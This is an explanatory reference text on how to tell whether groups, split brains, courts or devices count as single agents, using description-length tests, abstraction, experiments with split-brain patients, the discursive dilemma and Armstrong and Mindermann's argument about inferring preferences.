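| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the country model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

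In the first row, the country model is exact, so the remaining error of 0.062 must come from an imperfectly trained network. Imperfect training probably also causes some of the 0.142 error for median voting. But the median voter may change when other countries pollute more, so one utility function of the assumed form may not fit exactly.

A low error is also weaker evidence of agency than it seems, because the translation is so flexible. Setting α to 2(q + δQ) makes the equation true for any level of pollution a country ends up with. If the network could calculate these values perfectly, the country model would fit any deterministic voting rule, even one that chose the level by counting the letters in the citizens' names. The good result for median voting is therefore better evidence that the outcome is easy to predict from citizens' preferences than that the countries pursue goals. A stricter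 test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens, so that its response to other countries would have to follow from its utility. Jørgensen and colleagues leave such restrictions on the translation to be decided case by case.

The result for the random dictator can't prove that those countries aren't agents. The network receives the citizens' preferences but not the identity of the citizen who will be drawn. In the country with three citizens, predicting the average level of 4 would be wrong by 2, 1 or 3, depending on who is drawn. Random draws also explain why the baseline does nearly four times as badly here as under the other rules. Once we know the dictator, the country behaves exactly like an agent, because it does what is best by the dictator's utility. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude only that a translation is hard to learn for this rule. A translation that also took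 the draw as an input might well succeed.

### What each approach needs and charges for

The three main approaches differ in what the analyst has to know and in what counts against a proposed agent.

| Approach | What the analyst must know | What counts against a group |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest description | A record of behaviour, a list of possible goals and what each predicts | Bits for the grouping, the goals and the wrong predictions |
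| Kosoy's collective intent | All the decisions the group could make and the chances of each outcome | A joint decision that is never the only best one; complicated goals cost nothing |
| Abstraction (Jørgensen and colleagues) | A detailed causal model or enough experiments to replace it, and a standard of rationality | Any disagreement after a change; complicated goals and translations cost nothing |

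These tests can disagree about the same pair. Suppose the two couriers have met at the small depot every day for a year. By the shortest description, they are probably one agent, because the short goal "meet at the small depot" predicts both their routes. Kosoy's test also allows them to be one agent, since going there together is a definite choice. But the pair fails as an abstraction if each courier is only making the best response to the other, because a single agent that wanted to save time would use the large depot.

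An analyst could learn more by closing the small depot for a week and then reopening it. The couriers would probably meet at the large depot during that week. If they kept meeting there after the small depot reopened, "meet at the small depot" was never their goal, and the description that looked shortest for the first year would need extra bits to explain every later meeting. But this wouldn't show that they plan as one, since two couriers who only respond to each other would also have no reason to go back to the small depot.

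Penalizing goals for the length of their descriptions would also help the other two approaches. Kosoy's test would no longer accept every definite choice, and Jørgensen and colleagues' framework could reject the indifferent goal that fits a tyre. Their framework would also need to penalize the length of the translation. The network in the voting simulation has about 260,000 adjustable weights. Even at one bit per weight, describing the network would take far longer than listing the five pollution levels for all 500 tests. By contrast, the translation for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting just adds up the citizens' utilities, which takes one line to describe.

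## Applying the tests to divided brains and to committees

Two people can agree about everything a split-brain patient does and still disagree about whether the patient is one agent or two. In the case of a court with three judges, everyone accepts that the judges are three agents, but people disagree about whether the court is a fourth.

### The split-brain operation

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves, or hemispheres, of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to relieve severe epilepsy when drugs have failed. According to the review *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), some patients also lost smaller bundles between the hemispheres, but connections deeper in the brain stayed intact in every patient.

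*A little history goes a long way* describes how Roger Sperry noticed that patients seemed remarkably unaffected by having their corpus callosum cut, and wondered what it was for. His group began with cats and monkeys, cutting the corpus callosum and the crossing of the optic nerves so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. When they trained an animal on a task with one eye covered and then covered the other eye instead, the animal had to learn the task again.

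Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues then tested human patients. Each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. Patients could name a picture shown on the right. When it was shown on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but the left hand could still pick out the matching object. A patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left, and did not know why. In another example, "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports only "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand, and never combines the two words.

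These results suggest two agents, but in daily life the patients behave normally and say they feel unchanged. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported tests of two patients with complete cuts. Neither could compare pictures across the two sides of the visual field. But they could tell whether something had appeared anywhere in the field, and they did well above chance at judging its location, tilt and identity. They did equally well on all four judgements whether they answered by voice, with the left hand or with the right.

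de Haan and colleagues discuss three explanations for such unity, which may all be partly true. Deep connections may carry some information across. Each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. Or one hemisphere may pick up cues from what the other makes the body do, such as slight movements of the eyes or face.

Research on a newer group of patients has revived the dispute. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut (NR, TJ and LJ) with a fourth, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of it at the back. The table shows how many answers were right on tasks that required both hemispheres.

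| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are visible on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Say whether the numbers of fingers on the two sides match | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | – | 2 of 4 |
| Show on one hand the place of a touch on the other | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

All four did well when a single hemisphere could do the whole task. TJ, for example, located all 26 touches when she answered with the same hand.

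Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unity that Pinto and colleagues had reported, and suspect that the earlier patients relied on cues. But the two studies used different tasks. Counting fingers takes more information than noticing that something is there, and the patients gave all their answers about fingers aloud, so those answers can't show whether it matters which hand responds. The numbers are also small. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand, when guessing would have given about one. Bekir and colleagues count this as a failure because it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

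BT is also a single case. He had his operation at 22 and took the tests about six years later, while the others took them between six months and three years after surgery. Bekir and colleagues suggest that his brain may have had time to reorganise around the remaining fibres. Some earlier patients with similar remnants were tested within six months of surgery and had lost part of the transfer between hemispheres.

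### Counting agents in a split brain

The separation test measures how much information passes between the hemispheres, which anatomy alone doesn't reveal. A patient who always matches a touch to the correct finger out of five has moved log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits from one hemisphere to the other, and one who guesses has moved none. By this measure, BT's hemispheres are not separate and TJ's are, at least for touch. Brain scans support the result for BT. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025) reports that a small remnant of the callosal fibers can be enough for the hemispheres to work together fully.

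After a complete cut, the result depends on which tasks the analyst records. Patients who can't compare shapes across the midline can often still judge whether two lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. They can also see two flashes on different sides as one moving dot. The hemispheres look separate if the analyst records only shape comparisons, but the line and movement tasks show that some information still passes between them.

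Scans can also suggest a connection that isn't there. In some patients with complete cuts, activity in certain sensory and motor networks is still correlated across the hemispheres, though the patients fail tasks that need both. An abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society describes an experiment testing whether shared input could explain this. Eight patients, six with complete cuts, watched a film in the scanner. If both hemispheres respond to the same film, their activity will be correlated even if they exchange nothing. Another abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2025) reports that simulated cuts in healthy brains left too few connections for widespread cooperation between the hemispheres.

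Information can also travel between the hemispheres through the outside world. In one experiment, a digit appeared on Joe's left. He guessed aloud, his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the answer was higher or lower, and eventually he said the right number. If the analyst records the pointing, it explains how the information reached the speaking hemisphere, and the hemispheres look like two agents playing a guessing game. Otherwise, the same information looks like a leak between them. De Haan and colleagues add that Joe may have known the digit all along and found it hard to say, in which case the game only helped him find the word.

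There is much less evidence of separate goals. In the classic experiments, both hands do what the experimenter asks and differ only in what information they use. The best evidence for two goals is the "alien hand", which moves outside the speaking patient's control, but reports of it come mostly from the period soon after surgery.

Planning is easier to divide. When TJ tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks, her right hand couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then copied five of six patterns correctly. One hemisphere could plan the pattern, while the other explained the failure. But *Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient, DDC, who was very poor at matching things across the midline, though he felt confident of his answers. He could combine information from both sides when the task made him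 work slowly, one step at a time. So two hemispheres that fail at a quick comparison may still be able to work through a plan together.

We can apply description length to an invented version of the classic experiment. On each of 40 trials, a patient sees a different picture on each side and points to one of them with the hand that the experimenter names. If the two pictures are equally likely to be chosen, the choices take 40 bits to describe. If the rule "each hand follows the opposite side" takes 8 bits to state and is right 90% of the time, the corrections take 18.8 bits, for a total of 26.8. Giving the second hemisphere its own goal, "the same as the first", adds another bit and improves no prediction. So the record clearly favours divided information, but it favours one goal over two by only 2 to 1. For the patients of Pinto and colleagues, even the rule about hands would add 8 bits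 without improving prediction, because it didn't matter which hand they used.

For BT, all four criteria favour one agent. For TJ, separation and planning favour two agents, goals favour one, and description length barely distinguishes between the two answers. An experimenter needs a situation in which one agent would behave differently from two. De Haan and colleagues suggest asking a patient to choose freely among four options and indicate the choice by imagining something specific, such as an activity. A scanner could then read a choice from each hemisphere at the same time.

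Two independent sequences of choices over 20 rounds take 80 bits to describe. If the hemispheres always choose alike, 40 bits are enough, and if they match 85% of the time, the total is about 57. A match rate above 25% would not prove there is a single chooser, because the hemispheres share a history and could have the same preferences. If each independently picked the same favourite option 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, they would match in 52% of rounds. The analyst should compare the match rate with the rate expected from each hemisphere's habits.

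### Agents and conscious subjects

De Haan and colleagues use "agent" for something with its own first-person perspective, so they count conscious subjects. The tests in this reference count parts that pursue goals, so the two numbers may differ. For example, a court could be an agent under these tests whether or not it is conscious.

A hemisphere might also be conscious without being an agent. In an operation called hemispherotomy, surgeons leave a damaged hemisphere in the skull but cut nearly all its connections to the rest of the brain and the body. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* treats it as an open question whether such a hemisphere could be conscious. Even if it were, it would have no way to act, so it would not count as an agent by any test of behaviour.

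Theories of consciousness also disagree about complete splits. According to integrated information theory, consciousness belongs to whichever system integrates information more than any system that overlaps with it. A split brain integrates much more information within each hemisphere than between the two, so the theory predicts two subjects. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Christof Koch argues that partial and complete splits provide evidence for this prediction. Under recurrent processing theory, one subject can experience information that the brain never combines, so a patient could remain one subject who has trouble reporting everything at once. Philosophers have also suggested intermediate cases, such as two subjects who share some experiences but not others.

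A university news article, *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), announced that a few fibres "can unify consciousness", but the patients' tests measured whether information from one hemisphere could guide a response from the other. The results, including BT's scores, support a claim about integration. Inferring the number of subjects from them also requires a theory of consciousness.

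### The discursive dilemma

A court has to decide whether a defendant must pay damages. By law, he must pay if there was a valid contract (p) and he broke it (q). The three judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract (p) | Broken (q) | Must pay (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the *discursive dilemma*, each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". If three judges each accept p half the time and q half the time, with their votes on p and q all independent, this happens in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of votes, or about 9% of cases.

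In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with a similar rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a rule works for every consistent set of votes, gives each judge equal weight and treats every proposition the same way. Then the number of judges who accept a proposition decides whether the court accepts it. In the table, p, q and "not both" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. So is rejecting all three if the court has to take a view on everything, because it then accepts "not p", "not q" and "both".

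The court can restore consistency by voting only on p and q and deriving the rest. It then orders the defendant to pay, although two of the three judges think he shouldn't. Or it can vote only on whether he must pay, but then it has to give up p or q to explain its ruling. Either way, it overrides a majority of the judges on at least one question. List and Pettit conclude that a group can be a consistent agent only if it sometimes holds views that most of its members reject.

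In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit argues that any group with purposes will face this dilemma and must impose reason on the group as a whole. A group can't avoid the dilemma by taking one question at a time. If a committee accepts p in January and q in February, it is committed to "p and q" in March, even if most members vote against it. If people rely on the committee to act on its earlier decisions, it can't ignore this conflict as a crowd could.

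Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds a puzzle in this account. The members become an agent by undertaking to reason together, but a joint undertaking seems to need an agent to make it. The puzzle is easy to solve for a court, because a legislature can impose the procedure before the judges meet. For friends who found a charity, one possible answer is that each friend separately agrees to follow a procedure, and the group becomes an agent only when the procedure starts to govern what they do.

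### Does consistency make a court an agent?

Consistency does make a court's published rulings easier to describe. If the court derives "p and q" from its rulings on p and q, a reader who knows the first two rulings needs no more bits for the third. If the court instead holds a separate majority vote on each of the three, with the same independent votes as before, the reader needs another 0.24 bits on average for the third ruling, or 24 bits over 100 cases.

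But a clerk who has the judges' votes can predict every ruling without attributing any view to the court, using the rule "take the majority on p and on q, and order payment if both pass." A program of a few lines could follow this rule. So the court fails the comparison between an agent model and a mechanism model when the votes are its inputs, just as the driver failed it when the display was her input. Moen (2023) reports in *Groups as fictional agents* that List and Pettit support their realism about group agents by arguing that some group attitudes can't be explained at the level of individuals. That claim is true if the explanation may use only the members' votes on the proposition in question. In the table, one vote in three for "must pay" leads to an order to pay. If judge A had accepted everything and the others nothing, the same one vote in three would have led to no order. The judges'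 votes on p and q fully explain both outcomes.

The judges may also vote strategically. Judge B thinks the defendant shouldn't have to pay, and sees that an honest vote for p will make him pay. If she votes against p, it fails by two votes to one and he keeps his money. The court still looks like a consistent agent from outside, but one judge's private goal explains its ruling. Most of its members don't share its apparent view that there was no valid contract. Critics of List and Pettit argue that treating the group as one agent hides such incentives.

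The other tests give little support for treating the court as a single agent either. A strict separation test would group the judges together because they hear the same evidence and talk to one another, while a looser one would keep them apart because each has a life outside the court. The judges plan individually and in their discussions. Counting their votes doesn't involve comparing consequences, so it doesn't add another planner.

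An intervention could still reveal that the court has a goal. Suppose a higher court starts to overturn rulings whose reasons don't support them. If the judges then change how they vote so that their rulings survive, the court is responding to consequences. If the court ignores the change, it is only carrying out a rule. If only the legislature can change the procedure, then it is the legislature that adapts, just as a thermostat's designers adapt rather than the thermostat.

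### Watching a group or talking to it

Pettit has argued that behaviour alone doesn't justify treating a group as an agent. A group acts seldom, in a narrow range of situations, and only through its members, so an observer can usually explain what it does by the members' own plans. But people can also deal with the group as they would with a person, asking what it thinks, pointing out that it has contradicted itself, and holding it to its promises. If it answers for itself and changes course when challenged, they have a reason that an onlooker lacks to treat it as an agent. Speech has a similar role in Pettit's more recent account (2023), whose five elements of group agency are flexibility in pursuing purposes, the members' acquiescence, authorising a voice, constructing that voice, and the capacity for commitment.

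A defender of the behavioural tests can answer that promises and replies are behaviour too, so no special kind of evidence seems necessary. Suppose a court announces that it will side with tenants in a certain kind of dispute, and does so in 18 of the next 20 cases. If either side was otherwise equally likely to win, the announcement shortens the description of the rulings from 20 bits to about 9.4, not counting the bits for the announcement itself. Talking to a group is also an intervention, and an analyst learns more from a challenge that makes the group change its mind than from many uneventful years of rulings.

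Pettit's side still has a good reply, which is that recording what a group says requires knowing who speaks for it and when. A judge's sentence counts as the court's statement if it appears in a signed ruling, but not if the judge says it at dinner. The members and the public settle who speaks for the group by whom they authorise and whom they hold responsible, and an analyst who observed only sounds and movements might never work this out. Holding a group to its word may also make it more consistent, in which case the engagement used to detect the agent also helps produce it.

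The conversation test seems right for groups that speak, but it can't be a general test, because ant colonies have no spokesman. In a split-brain patient, the left hemisphere controls speech, so conversation alone would suggest one agent and miss whatever the right hemisphere knows. Joe's hand could answer for his right hemisphere only because the experimenters had designed a game in which he could respond by pointing.

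### Groups that sustain themselves or reason together

Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, applies the enactive approach of Barandiaran and colleagues to groups. To be an agent, a group must first be an individual, which requires it to sustain itself. If process A sustains B, B sustains C, and C sustains A, the three form one system. Each process must also run down without the others, which distinguishes a plant from a crystal that simply persists. Something can be necessary to a system without being part of it, as customers are to a business. Similarly, the sun is not part of a plant, because the plant needs the sun but doesn't sustain it.

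By this standard, corporations, political parties and universities can be agents, while reading groups and couples are only people with shared intentions. Lewis-Martin offers strikes as evidence that a company can be an agent, because most of its staff could hardly strike against its aims if those aims were simply their own. But a strike could also be a conflict between the staff and the owners, which doesn't require a further agent. A panel of three judges that meets for one case probably isn't an individual, since the state pays for it and appoints its members. The wider court system has a better claim to being one. A split-brain patient is one individual whatever the experiments show, because both hemispheres help keep the same body alive and depend on it.

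The account can include a company's machines and automatic processes, which matter to its survival even though they accept no common purpose. But it can also draw the boundary too widely. A factory and its only supplier may keep each other in business while bargaining hard over every contract, and the account would then put two parties with opposed goals inside the same boundary.

Carol Rovane instead draws the boundary by reasoning. She holds that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to deliberate from a single standpoint, which Lewis-Martin summarises as resolving conflicts among beliefs, accepting what they imply, and putting preferences in order. On this view, the three judges form an agent if they undertake to settle cases by the court's earlier findings. Judge B reasons from the court's standpoint when she drafts an order to pay that she personally thinks wrong, and from her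 own when she complains about it at home. A split-brain patient is one agent if learning of a conflict between the two hands leads to an effort to resolve it, and two if each hemisphere only keeps its own beliefs in order.

Lewis-Martin objects that Rovane describes groups in terms of human minds, even though plants and bacteria pursue their own survival without beliefs or commitments. He also says that commitment doesn't separate a party's members from supporters who only urge their friends to vote for it. Rovane could answer that those supporters take no part in the party's deliberation. Her account would then be clear about where a group's reasoning ends, but it leaves out the machines and unwilling staff that carry out the group's decisions. Her boundary may suit a reader who wants to know who is responsible for a ruling, but working out what would keep a company running requires a boundary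 that includes those machines and staff.

### Agents inside agents

If a court can be an agent and its judges certainly are, agents can contain other agents. Kulveit calls this hierarchical agency and wants a theory of it with three features. It should use the same kind of mathematical object at every level, so a theory in which agents vote to produce a contract would not qualify. It should be able to describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the larger agent gains power at its members' expense. And its objects should have something like beliefs and goals. The larger agent needn't be the more powerful one. A university tea society, for example, may have its own aims but much less influence than any of its members.

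Kulveit also applies the idea to single minds, which may suppress some of their desires or reach a compromise among them. One objection is that applying it this way is of little use. A mind has components with different abilities, but a component that stores memories or recognises faces need not be an agent that wants to do so. The idea that a mind is made up of agents has, since at least Marvin Minsky, been more popular among computer scientists than among neuroscientists.

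We can test the objection by comparing description lengths. Suppose someone decides on each of 30 evenings whether to work or rest, and one set of preferences predicts 80% of the decisions. Splitting the person into a part that wants to work and a part that wants to rest takes another 12 bits and raises the accuracy to 85%. The higher accuracy saves only 3.4 bits, so the objection is correct for this record. At these accuracies, the split would shorten the total description only if the record covered more than 100 evenings. In the pointing experiment, dividing the brain's information saved 13 bits in 40 trials, so parts of a brain can be worth describing separately, but adding a second goal didn't save enough to offset the one bit it added.

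A shortest description can include more than one level. Suppose three judges each vote on two questions in 100 cases, for a total of 600 votes. The court has a known aim, such as protecting tenants, that takes 30 bits to state, and each judge's own aims take 40 bits.

| Description | Votes predicted | Bits for goals | Bits for votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goals | – | 0 | 600 | 600 |
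| The court's aim only | 80% | 30 | 433 | 463 |
| The judges' aims only | 85% | 120 | 366 | 486 |
| Both, if each explains votes the other misses | 95% | 150 | 172 | 322 |
| Both, if they mostly explain the same votes | 86% | 150 | 351 | 501 |

The accuracy with both sets of aims could plausibly be anywhere between the last two rows. If it is 95%, the shortest description contains four agents, which are the three judges and the court they make up. If it is 86%, the shortest description contains only the court, even though the judges' own aims predict more votes than the court's aim does. Integrated information theory would have to pick one of these overlapping systems as the conscious one, but a code can use a goal at any level where stating it saves more bits than it takes. If the analyst had recorded only the published rulings and not the votes, the judges' separate aims would have nothing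 to explain, and the description would not include the judges.

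## Checking how far the answer depends on the analyst's choices

Whether a court's judges appear in the shortest description depends on whether the analyst records their votes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on choices like this. They call a full set of such choices a *reference frame*.

### Four conditions and four choices

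Abel and colleagues start from Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency, which concern a boundary, the source of action and a goal. They list adaptivity, which means adjusting outputs to inputs in pursuit of the goal, as a separate fourth condition. They argue that nobody can check any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system doesn't determine.

Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can fall inside or outside the person's boundary depending on the activity. A learning program that processes its observations with a neural network raises the same problem. Its boundary could include the whole network and the random number generator, or only the last few layers, and this choice can change the program's best policy.

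Whether something counts as the source of an action depends on the variables in the causal model. Kenton and colleagues offer a procedure for deciding this in cases like a bird flapping its wings, where the bird seems to be the source, or a wall falling when a wrecking ball hits it, where the wall doesn't. They acknowledge that the procedure finds agents only relative to the chosen variables.

Goals are too easy to attribute. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An analyst needs some further principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless. Whether a system is adaptive similarly depends on the analyst's definition. A policy that takes different actions in different states is adaptive if any change in output counts, but fixed if only a change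 in how it responds to the same state counts.

We can draw a working thermostat in two ways to see how the choices add up:

| Choice | Generous frame | Strict frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Sensor, dial and switch | Switch only |
| Source of action | Model includes only the thermostat and the room | Model also includes the designers, who chose the rule |
| Goal | Any goal that fits the behaviour | Only a goal that predicts better than a mechanism |
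| Adaptivity | Any change of output | Only a change in the rule |
| Is it an agent? | Yes | No |

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. Their claims are mostly about what can happen in many or nearly all systems. They show that two plausible frames can disagree about a system, but not that every pair of plausible frames does. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track, yet whether two trains collide doesn't depend on the frame. Some agent boundaries might also be the same in every plausible frame.

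### Preferring simple frames

An analyst could limit the choice by always using the simplest frame. Abel and colleagues mention Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, only as one of several principles that researchers have used to narrow down possible goals. They treat any such principle as a further commitment, and so as part of the frame. They are unsure which principles for selecting frames are defensible, but suggest that one could develop Dennett's intentional stance into a rule that favours frames with more predictive or explanatory power.

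Simplicity alone can't be used to choose a frame, because the simplest frame has one variable and no boundaries. It can help only among frames that account for the same record, and even then its justification is disputed. Daniel Herrmann has argued that learning theory gives no reason to prefer simple hypotheses, because equally efficient methods could favour the most complex ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he leaves out features of the standard methods that rule out these complexity-favouring alternatives. But they defend the standard methods as a pragmatic basis for practical algorithms. On that view, an analyst may use simplicity because it works, without claiming that boundaries in the world tend to be simple.

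### Changing the description language

Simplicity also depends on the language of description. The *invariance theorem* limits how much this can matter. Let K₁(x) and K₂(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that print the data x in two general-purpose programming languages. Then

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. To prove this, one writes an interpreter for the second language in the first. Putting the interpreter in front of any program in the second language turns it into a program in the first, so K₁(x) is at most K₂(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

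Suppose c is 100 bits. In one language, the agent model of a driver takes 500 bits in total and the mechanism model takes 560, so the agent model leads by 60 bits. This language has a built-in command for finding the best route. In a language without the command, the agent model needs another 100 bits to define it, while the mechanism model doesn't use it and stays at 560, so the mechanism model leads by 40 bits. At worst, the new language would also shorten the mechanism model by 100 bits, increasing its lead to 140.

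These 60 bits came from a record of 100 moves. If the agent model goes on saving 0.6 bits per move, its lead grows while the constant stays the same:

| Moves recorded | Agent model's lead | Lead if the agent model needs 100 more bits | Lead in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | −40 | −140 |
| 200 | 120 | 20 | −80 |
| 400 | 240 | 140 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 400 |

Studying several candidates together helps in the same way, because a code has to define route-finding only once. The car that passed 20 junctions gave the agent model a lead of 14.6 bits, which a 100-bit definition would more than cancel. Ten such cars would give a lead of 146 bits, or 46 bits after subtracting the definition.

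More data doesn't help when two models make the same predictions. The thermostat's two models differed by 2 bits however long the record was, so a change of language can always reverse the choice between them. The constant can also be arbitrarily large, because an analyst could design a language in which a favourite model takes a single bit. The analyst should therefore choose the language before looking at the data.

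Nobody can apply the theorem directly, because no program can compute, for every string, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose there were such a program, 10,000 bits long. We could add a few instructions that make it go through all strings in order and print the first whose shortest program has at least a million bits. The combined program would be little more than 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print.

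An analyst can still put an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that prints the data, because any program that prints the data is at least as long as the shortest one. In practice, researchers compare the best models in restricted classes, as Orseau and colleagues did with devices that took one cell and one past move as input. If the agent model does better, it has outperformed only the mechanisms in the class, and a better mechanism may exist outside it.

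The invariance theorem doesn't apply to these comparisons, because one restricted code may be unable to simulate another. Suppose a driver turns left and right alternately at 1,000 junctions that all look alike. A code that can refer to her last turn can describe this in a few bits, while one that can refer only to the junction in front of her needs about 1,000 bits, and the gap grows as the record gets longer.

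### Separating a goal from a way of planning

Even with a fixed language, choosing the simplest explanation may not reveal what an agent wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose that an observer knows a person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer tries to split the policy into a reward function, which represents the goal, and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits if the planner turns that reward function into the person's policy.

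Many pairs fit. Those for a driver who usually finds her way to the airport include:

| Pair | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Finds good routes, with some typical mistakes | Reaching the airport |
| Indifferent | Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy does, otherwise 0 |
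| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy does, otherwise 0 |
| Negated | Does for any reward what the intended planner would do for its opposite | Not reaching the airport |

The middle three are degenerate, because each just repeats the policy in the form of a planner or a reward. They are also about as short as any fitting pair can be. One can build the indifferent pair by applying the shortest pair's planner to its reward, which gives the policy, and then wrapping the policy in a planner that ignores rewards. These steps take only a few bits in a reasonable language. If the shortest pair takes 1,000 bits and the steps take 20, the indifferent pair takes at most 1,020. Similar steps produce the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The negated pair adds only two minus signs to the intended one, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer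 the explanation that the agent wants to reach the airport over the explanation that it wants to avoid it.

Penalizing slow programs doesn't solve the problem, since the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similar in length doesn't solve it either. That would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but one could still divide the length between planner and reward in any proportion by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others.

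Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, mainly because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, experimenters found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The planner would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

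This reasoning shows that the intended pair is long, but perhaps the shortest way to produce human behaviour is equally long because it contains human goals and biases. One could make the same complaint about physics, since a theory whose initial conditions list everything that will ever happen, and whose laws do nothing, also fits all the evidence. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The conjecture is therefore much weaker than the proofs. But the negated pair is still a problem, because it is never more than a few bits longer than the intended one.

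### Which boundaries are at risk

All the pairs that fit produce the same behaviour, so switching between them changes no prediction. Results that don't mention goals don't depend on which pair the analyst chooses. These include the information that leaks across a boundary, how a part's behaviour changes after an intervention, and what a system can no longer do when one of its parts is disabled.

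A boundary that depends on the parts' goals may also depend on the analyst's choices, because different goals can explain the same behavior. Suppose one analyst thinks a driver and her navigation device both want to reach the airport. Another thinks the device wants to keep her away and is as bad at this as possible. Their descriptions make the same predictions and may differ in length by only 2 or 3 bits, but the pair could be a single agent under the first description and are opponents under the second. The verdict on an adviser with a secret goal can change for the same reason.

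The comparison between an agent model and a mechanism model may also be unreliable if the code admits every program. The indifferent pair is a mechanism model with an empty goal attached, and by the theorem it is nearly as short as any agent model. Restricted classes avoid this problem by limiting what a mechanism can do, but the result then depends on those limits.

How much this matters depends on the analyst's purpose. *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes between attributing goals to people to predict them and attributing goals to find out what they want and satisfy it. The minus signs matter to an analyst who wants to serve the agent inside the boundary, but not to one who only wants the boundary with the shortest description.

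### Adding assumptions about planners

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which state what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which goals are likely. They think people must share such assumptions because people often agree about what others want. The test by Orseau and colleagues includes one such assumption. It allows only planners that take the best action except for random mistakes, so the analyst can't invent a new planner for each goal. With four possible moves, limiting the error rate to 3/4 would also exclude agents that consistently do the opposite of what they want.

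In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that wrongly assuming a systematically irrational person makes random mistakes can give worse results than not inferring the person's goal at all. But they also found that an irrational person can reveal more about a goal than a perfectly rational one if the observer models the irrationality correctly.

Suppose the airport lies north of a junction and the stadium south, but the fastest route to both is a motorway to the east. A driver who plans well takes the motorway either way, so her turn doesn't show her destination. A short-sighted driver turns straight towards her destination, so if both places are equally likely, her turn provides 1 bit of information about where she is going. An observer who wrongly thinks she plans well would see her turn north and conclude that she isn't going to the airport.

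Looking inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let him win, but he is playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. If we could read her decision procedure, we could check whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour. This works only if we know what the parts of the procedure represent, which is easy to see in a program with accurate labels but not in a brain.

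### Goals that fit anything

A constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same value, makes every action optimal. If an agent is whatever acts optimally for some utility function, then everything is an agent. Allowing a goal that just lists what the system did also makes everything an agent.

Description length deals with these two cases differently. Suppose the broken thermostat has 32 possible settings and sends 20° on 100 occasions.

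| Description | Bits to state it | Bits for the outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is indifferent to all outcomes | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| It wants exactly these 100 outputs | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| It wants to send 20° | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Mechanism: it always sends 20° | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The constant utility function is trivial to state, but it predicts nothing because an indifferent agent might choose any setting. Listing the outputs doesn't shorten the description, and "it wants to send 20°" is no shorter than the mechanism, so the record gives no reason to call the thermostat an agent.

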